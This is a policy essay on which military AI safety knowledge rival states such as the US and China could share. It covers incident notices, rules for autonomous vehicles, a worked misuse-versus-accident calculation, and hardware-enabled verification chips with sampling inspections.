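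Some evidence also suggests that the two governments could agree on wording. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents, including regulations and companies' descriptions of their models, and finds considerable agreement about making AI reliable and telling users how it works. The comparison uses documents collected in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American material. Similar wording in civilian rules would make a joint protocol easier to draft, but it doesn't show that either military would follow one.

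### Can a state share safety without sharing capability?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, advises Washington to avoid giving China technical help, because much safety research can also make AI more capable. It recommends engaging on subjects such as incident reporting and risk-management protocols instead.

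Knowledge developed to make AI safer can also serve other purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. This can make a model less harmful, but it works just as well for any other values the raters hold. A test of hacking skill can become a training exercise that improves the skill. Scientists study how neural networks work internally largely to judge whether models are safe, but in a few cases this research has inspired more efficient designs. Those designs help developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

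Shoker and colleagues are more optimistic. They treat performance and safety as separate lines of research, so rivals could cooperate on safety without sharing their work on performance. For example, a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear physics is part of its performance, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure.

This distinction often fails for weapons. Training that teaches an interceptor to tell airliners from attack drones also makes it better at finding attack drones. The distinction is clearer for features that stop a weapon from doing something, such as a boundary it can't cross, a code it needs before it can fire, or a rule that it turns back when it loses its radio link. Because these features make a weapon more predictable and, if anything, slightly less effective, they are probably the best technical items to share with a rival.

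RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster, and accepts that even some non-technical cooperation could encourage a rival to use its weapons more widely. It also considers the objection that Chinese researchers would soon discover most American technical secrets anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. This reply now seems stronger for specialised military knowledge than for general AI methods, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public American ones.

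Bucknall and colleagues agree with RAND about protocols, but they also favor cooperation on verification research, which is technical and so doesn't fit RAND's advice. They have the better argument, because rivals need some way to check each other's promises, and a method that only one side designed is unlikely to convince the other. RAND also wants American and Chinese experts to start meeting now, because the nuclear record suggests that governments share complex safety technology only after their engineers have worked together. Experts who discuss only protocols will probably be slow to build the trust needed for that sharing.

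Shoker and colleagues list seven measures that governments or AI companies could adopt: hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, marks that show where content came from, joint red-teaming, table-top exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Hotlines, incident sharing and table-top exercises fit RAND's advice best. In a table-top exercise, officials from both sides talk through an imaginary crisis. They may learn how the other side would react to a runaway drone without seeing any code.

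Marks of origin could help governments detect forgeries such as the fake video from March 2022 that showed Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. A government that marked its genuine announcements could help a rival dismiss a forged order to attack, while giving away almost no military capability. But people can remove some marks from an image by compressing it, or add false marks to authentic material, so a rival would still want to call the government to check.

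### When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

A government that publishes a fault in military AI reveals it to everyone, including people who might exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines whether publication does more to help misuse or to prevent it. Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. The same is true of defenders, who also need an effective countermeasure and a way to put it in place.

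Openness tends to work well for ordinary software because, when somebody reports a flaw, the company can write one fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. If someone publishes a better method of imitating voices, for example, no software update can make people distrust a familiar voice on the telephone.

Publication helps moderately skilled attackers most, because the most skilled may already have the knowledge and the least skilled can't use it. Publishing a general insight mostly helps experienced researchers, while working code helps ordinary programmers and trained weights help almost anyone with a suitable computer. A laboratory can therefore limit misuse by describing a discovery without releasing the code.

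Suppose engineers find that a pattern of stripes makes recognition models mistake an attack drone for an airliner. An attacker can paint the stripes in a day, but if defenders need 30 days to retrain their models and update every interceptor, immediate publication leaves them exposed for about 29 days. The engineers could avoid most of this exposure by warning the defenders privately and publishing a month later.

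This approach is harder to use between rival armies, because each is both an attacker and a defender. A rival that receives the private warning can fix its interceptors, but it can also paint its own drones to exploit the same flaw. It's safer to warn a rival about faults that cause accidents but are of little use in an attack. If a widely used steering program makes patrol boats turn the wrong way after a restart, every navy nearby benefits when the others fix it.

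### What a state could share, item by item

The table rates eight kinds of military AI knowledge based on these arguments. The ratings are rough judgements and, except where noted, apply to sharing between rivals.

| Item | Gain in stability | Proliferation cost | Can the owner take it back? | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | High, if the rival believes them | Very low without technical details | No, but they quickly lose military value | The rival affected and nearby states |
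| Rules for autonomous vehicles | High where forces meet often | Very low | It can change or abandon the rules | Every state |
| Testing methods | Moderate | Low for an outline, higher for details | No | Outline for everyone; details for allies and perhaps rivals already using such systems |
| Safeguards against unauthorised use | Moderate to high | Low for the concept, higher for a design | No | Concept for everyone; design for allies |
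| Evaluation results | Moderate | Low to moderate, depending on the weaknesses they reveal | No, but they become outdated | Selected results for rivals; fuller ones for allies |
| Data | Usually low | Moderate to high | Only if the owner controls the computers that use it | Mainly allies |
| Model weights | Low | High | No | Close allies |
| Complete systems | Low, though they may protect a threatened ally | High | Only partly, by stopping parts and updates | Close allies |

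An incident notice needs to give only the time, the place, the type of vehicle, whether anyone ordered the action and what the vehicle will probably do next. The technical cause can wait, and the first explanation may be wrong anyway. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Shoker and colleagues describe how the commander of another American ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian but deferred to the cruiser's more advanced identification system. A notice that blamed only the machine or only the crew would have been misleading. Governments should therefore be free to correct a notice later without seeming to admit that they lied.

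Rivals can share rules for autonomous vehicles at little risk because the rules describe behaviour that the other side can see anyway. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) proposes extending existing American-Chinese agreements to uncrewed ships and aircraft, adopting standard signals, closing some areas to armed uncrewed vehicles and keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. It also recommends a way to signal that a vehicle is out of control, similar to the two red lights that a ship shows at night when it can't steer.

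Existing rules do not fully cover uncrewed aircraft. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), this would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But CNAS doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break an agreement can still do so. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s, more than ten years after the two countries had signed the agreement. In a crisis, a broken rule could also give the other side a reason to retaliate. Clear rules are therefore more useful for avoiding accidents than for stopping harassment.

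According to Breaking Defense, experts in a wargame that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States might benefit from following such rules even if China refused. This is plausible for rules about steering and signals, since a predictable boat is easier to avoid. The wargame is weaker evidence of how Chinese commanders would respond in practice.

Rules about when to shoot are harder to maintain. CNAS suggested in 2021 that a state could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every navy followed this rule and the software worked, no autonomous ship would start a fight. But states may abandon such rules during a war if obeying them becomes too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, naval custom restricted attacks on merchant ships, but submarines had to surface to follow the rules, which made them easy to attack, and governments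 abandoned the restrictions.

Testing methods give a recipient a moderate gain because it still has to use them well. Shoker and colleagues suggest naming the officials who approve a system's use, which reveals even less than an outline of the tests. A rival then learns whom to ask about a worrying weapon but very little about how the weapon works.

Safeguards against unauthorised use include coded locks, rules that require two people to approve a strike, and protection against the theft of model weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights without revealing their own defences, as they have done for encryption. Better protection would make it harder for armed groups to steal models from anyone, but also harder for governments to steal from their rivals, so intelligence agencies might object.

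Evaluation results would reassure a rival more if it could check them without gaining access to the model or the testing equipment. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure computing environments that let people test a model while keeping the test data private. A similar environment could let a state use its own images to test a rival's model without handing them over.

Some data is less dangerous to share than the table implies. Shoker and colleagues suggest that AI companies share examples of harmful requests so that their models learn to refuse them. Armies could similarly share pictures of airliners, ambulances and fishing boats in different weather so that their models learn not to target them. These pictures would still make a rival's model slightly better at picking out military targets, but labelled pictures of tanks would help it much more. Both sides would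 have to want the exchange, and the United States and China may not, because they already have plenty of data.

The case against sharing with a rival is clearest for model weights and complete systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove most safeguards from released weights fairly easily. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to undo, but a model trained without military data would be useless for targeting.

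### A worked decision

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's autonomous patrol boats have a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident that harms both countries, and that a test method from a more experienced navy would cut this to 0.5%. But sharing the method might also lead to misuse, meaning a harmful act that wouldn't otherwise have happened, such as an attack the rival attempts because its boats have become more reliable.

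Let q be the added yearly chance of misuse and h the harm from misuse compared with the harm from an accident. The benefit disappears when

q × h = 1% − 0.5% = 0.5%.

| Harm from misuse, compared with an accident (h) | Added yearly chance that cancels the benefit (q) |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 1% |
| Equally bad | 0.5% |
| Twice as bad | 0.25% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.05% |

Now suppose the navy instead shared the weights of its own steering and recognition models, that this would reduce accidents by the same amount as sharing the test method, and that misuse of either would be twice as bad as an accident. Sharing the test method adds a 0.05% yearly chance of misuse. Sharing the weights adds 0.5%, because armed groups might obtain a copy and the rival could search it for weaknesses. The next table measures harm in serious accidents per 1,000 years.

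| | Test method | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided through fewer accidents | 5 | 5 |
| Harm added through misuse | 1 | 10 |
| Overall result | Gain of 4 | Loss of 5 |

Even if the weights prevented every accident, sharing them would avoid 10 units of harm and add 10 through misuse, so better evidence about accidents can't justify the transfer on these numbers. The navy would need to show that the added chance of misuse was below 0.25%. This might be true if the rival and any armed groups could already download equally good models, because sharing would then add little risk.

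Misuse of the test method would have to be five times as likely as assumed to cancel the benefit of sharing it. The rival's response is a more serious uncertainty. The yearly accident risk falls to 0.5% only if the rival uses its boats as much as before. If it trusts them more and sends them out 80% more often, the risk is about 0.9%. Sharing then avoids only one unit of harm, which the added misuse cancels. A promise to keep the number of patrols steady would be worth having, especially since outsiders can check it by counting boats.

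The calculation also treats every year alike. If the rival would have fixed its own boats within two years, the benefit of sharing ends then, but an armed group could keep using stolen weights after that. Accounting for this difference would make irreversible transfers look worse than they do in the table.

Nobody has measured q for a military AI system, and officials who favour or oppose sharing could easily choose numbers that suit them. It would be fairer for separate teams to estimate the inputs before they know which decision each number supports. If their estimates of misuse ranged from 0.01% to 1%, whether sharing the weights is justified would remain unknown, and the fact that shared weights cannot be retrieved would be a good reason to wait.

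### Could hardware widen the list?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe a proposed device that attaches a security processor to a powerful AI chip. The processor would check what the chip is doing and issue statements that outsiders can verify. In a stricter version, it would also block programs that break agreed rules. The chip and processor would sit inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it.

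Such a device could make evaluation results much easier to share. A military data centre with no outside connection could run an agreed test and release only a short, verified statement that the model had passed. The rival wouldn't see the model or the images. Similar devices on drones might show that the software requires a person's approval before firing.

The devices might also let a state share a model without handing over a usable copy of its weights. The recipient could run the model privately on approved hardware but couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Aarne and Petrie add that the arrangement could prevent the state that shared the model from withdrawing it later, which would make a promise to share more credible. In the worked example, if the hardware cut the added chance of misuse from 0.5% to 0.1%, sharing the weights would change from a loss of 5 to a gain of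 3.

One of several pieces still missing is a way to turn military promises into rules that a chip can check. A processor might confirm that somebody pressed a button before a drone fired, but it couldn't verify that the person had looked at the target. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

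An army could also replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war began. Inspectors could rule this out only by examining how the chip connects to the rest of the drone, which might reveal other secrets. Many drones also don't need a powerful chip. The scheme focuses on the chips that run the largest models and would probably exempt many cheaper ones, so a small recognition model that leaked could run almost anywhere.

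Both sides would have to trust the device itself. Some experts suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a rival would reasonably fear that the device had been weakened too. Engineers from both countries could design the device together and justify each choice. Alternatively, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost could be acceptable, but the two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted.

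Then inspectors would have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With 100 compromised devices the chance would be just under 10%, and with one, 0.1%. Cameras in factories and random allocation of devices to buyers would improve these odds.

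Inspecting a sample of chips would have a fair chance of catching a state that trained a large forbidden model, because the state would need many compromised chips, but it might need only one to steal the weights of a shared model. Hardware of this kind could therefore make test results safe to share well before it makes weights safe.
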